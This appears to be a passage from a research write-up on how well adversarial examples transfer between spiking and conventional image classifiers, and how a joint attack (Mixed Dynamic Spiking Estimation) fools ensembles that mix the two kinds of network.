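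Nearly all adversarial examples transferred from a dense network to an SNN that started from its weights. Transfer was low between the vision transformer and the spiking ResNet, but it was about as low between two non-spiking networks, the transformer and a dense VGG-16. Two SNNs with different architectures and training also shared few adversarial examples. Differences in architecture and training therefore seem to affect transfer more than whether a network spikes.

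Some adversarial examples built on SNNs may also transfer poorly because the examples themselves are weak. The converted VGG-16 misclassified 98.6% of the examples built on the dense VGG-16 but only 57.6% of those built on itself, a clear sign that the surrogate attack missed many of its weaknesses.

Low transfer of adversarial examples between two networks doesn't make either one robust. Suppose one linear classifier uses only the left half of an image and another uses only the right half. An attack on the first doesn't change the half the second uses, so no examples transfer. But under an L∞ limit, an attacker can change both halves by the maximum amount and fool both classifiers. Under an L2 limit, an attack split equally between the halves has 71% of its full strength on each, so the pair is somewhat harder to fool than one classifier alone.

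Deep networks were similarly vulnerable to a joint attack. The best attack built on a single network fooled both the vision transformer and the spiking ResNet on 12.5% of images. Xu and colleagues' Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation, which adjusts its mix of the two networks' gradients at every step, fooled both on 96.8%. Across 13 pairs of undefended CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on 73.4% to 99.5% of images.

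A mixed ensemble can still help against an attacker who knows only one of its networks. If an example fools only one network, the two disagree, and the system can refuse to answer or ask a person. Xu and colleagues count a joint attack as successful whenever both networks are wrong, even if they give different wrong labels. A system that checks for disagreement might catch some of the attacks where the labels differ, but an attacker who knows about the check could aim for the same wrong label in both networks.

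Pairs of adversarially trained SNNs withstood the joint attack better. Auto-PGD succeeded on 56.0% of images against the ResNet-18 trained with generated images and on 100% against an SNN with a defence that controls how information spreads over time. Auto-PGD examples built on one of these networks fooled both on 8.1% of images, and the joint attack raised this to 25.4%. That is less than half the rate against the ResNet-18 alone, but it is harder to find examples that fool two networks at once, and the joint attack ran for only 40 steps.
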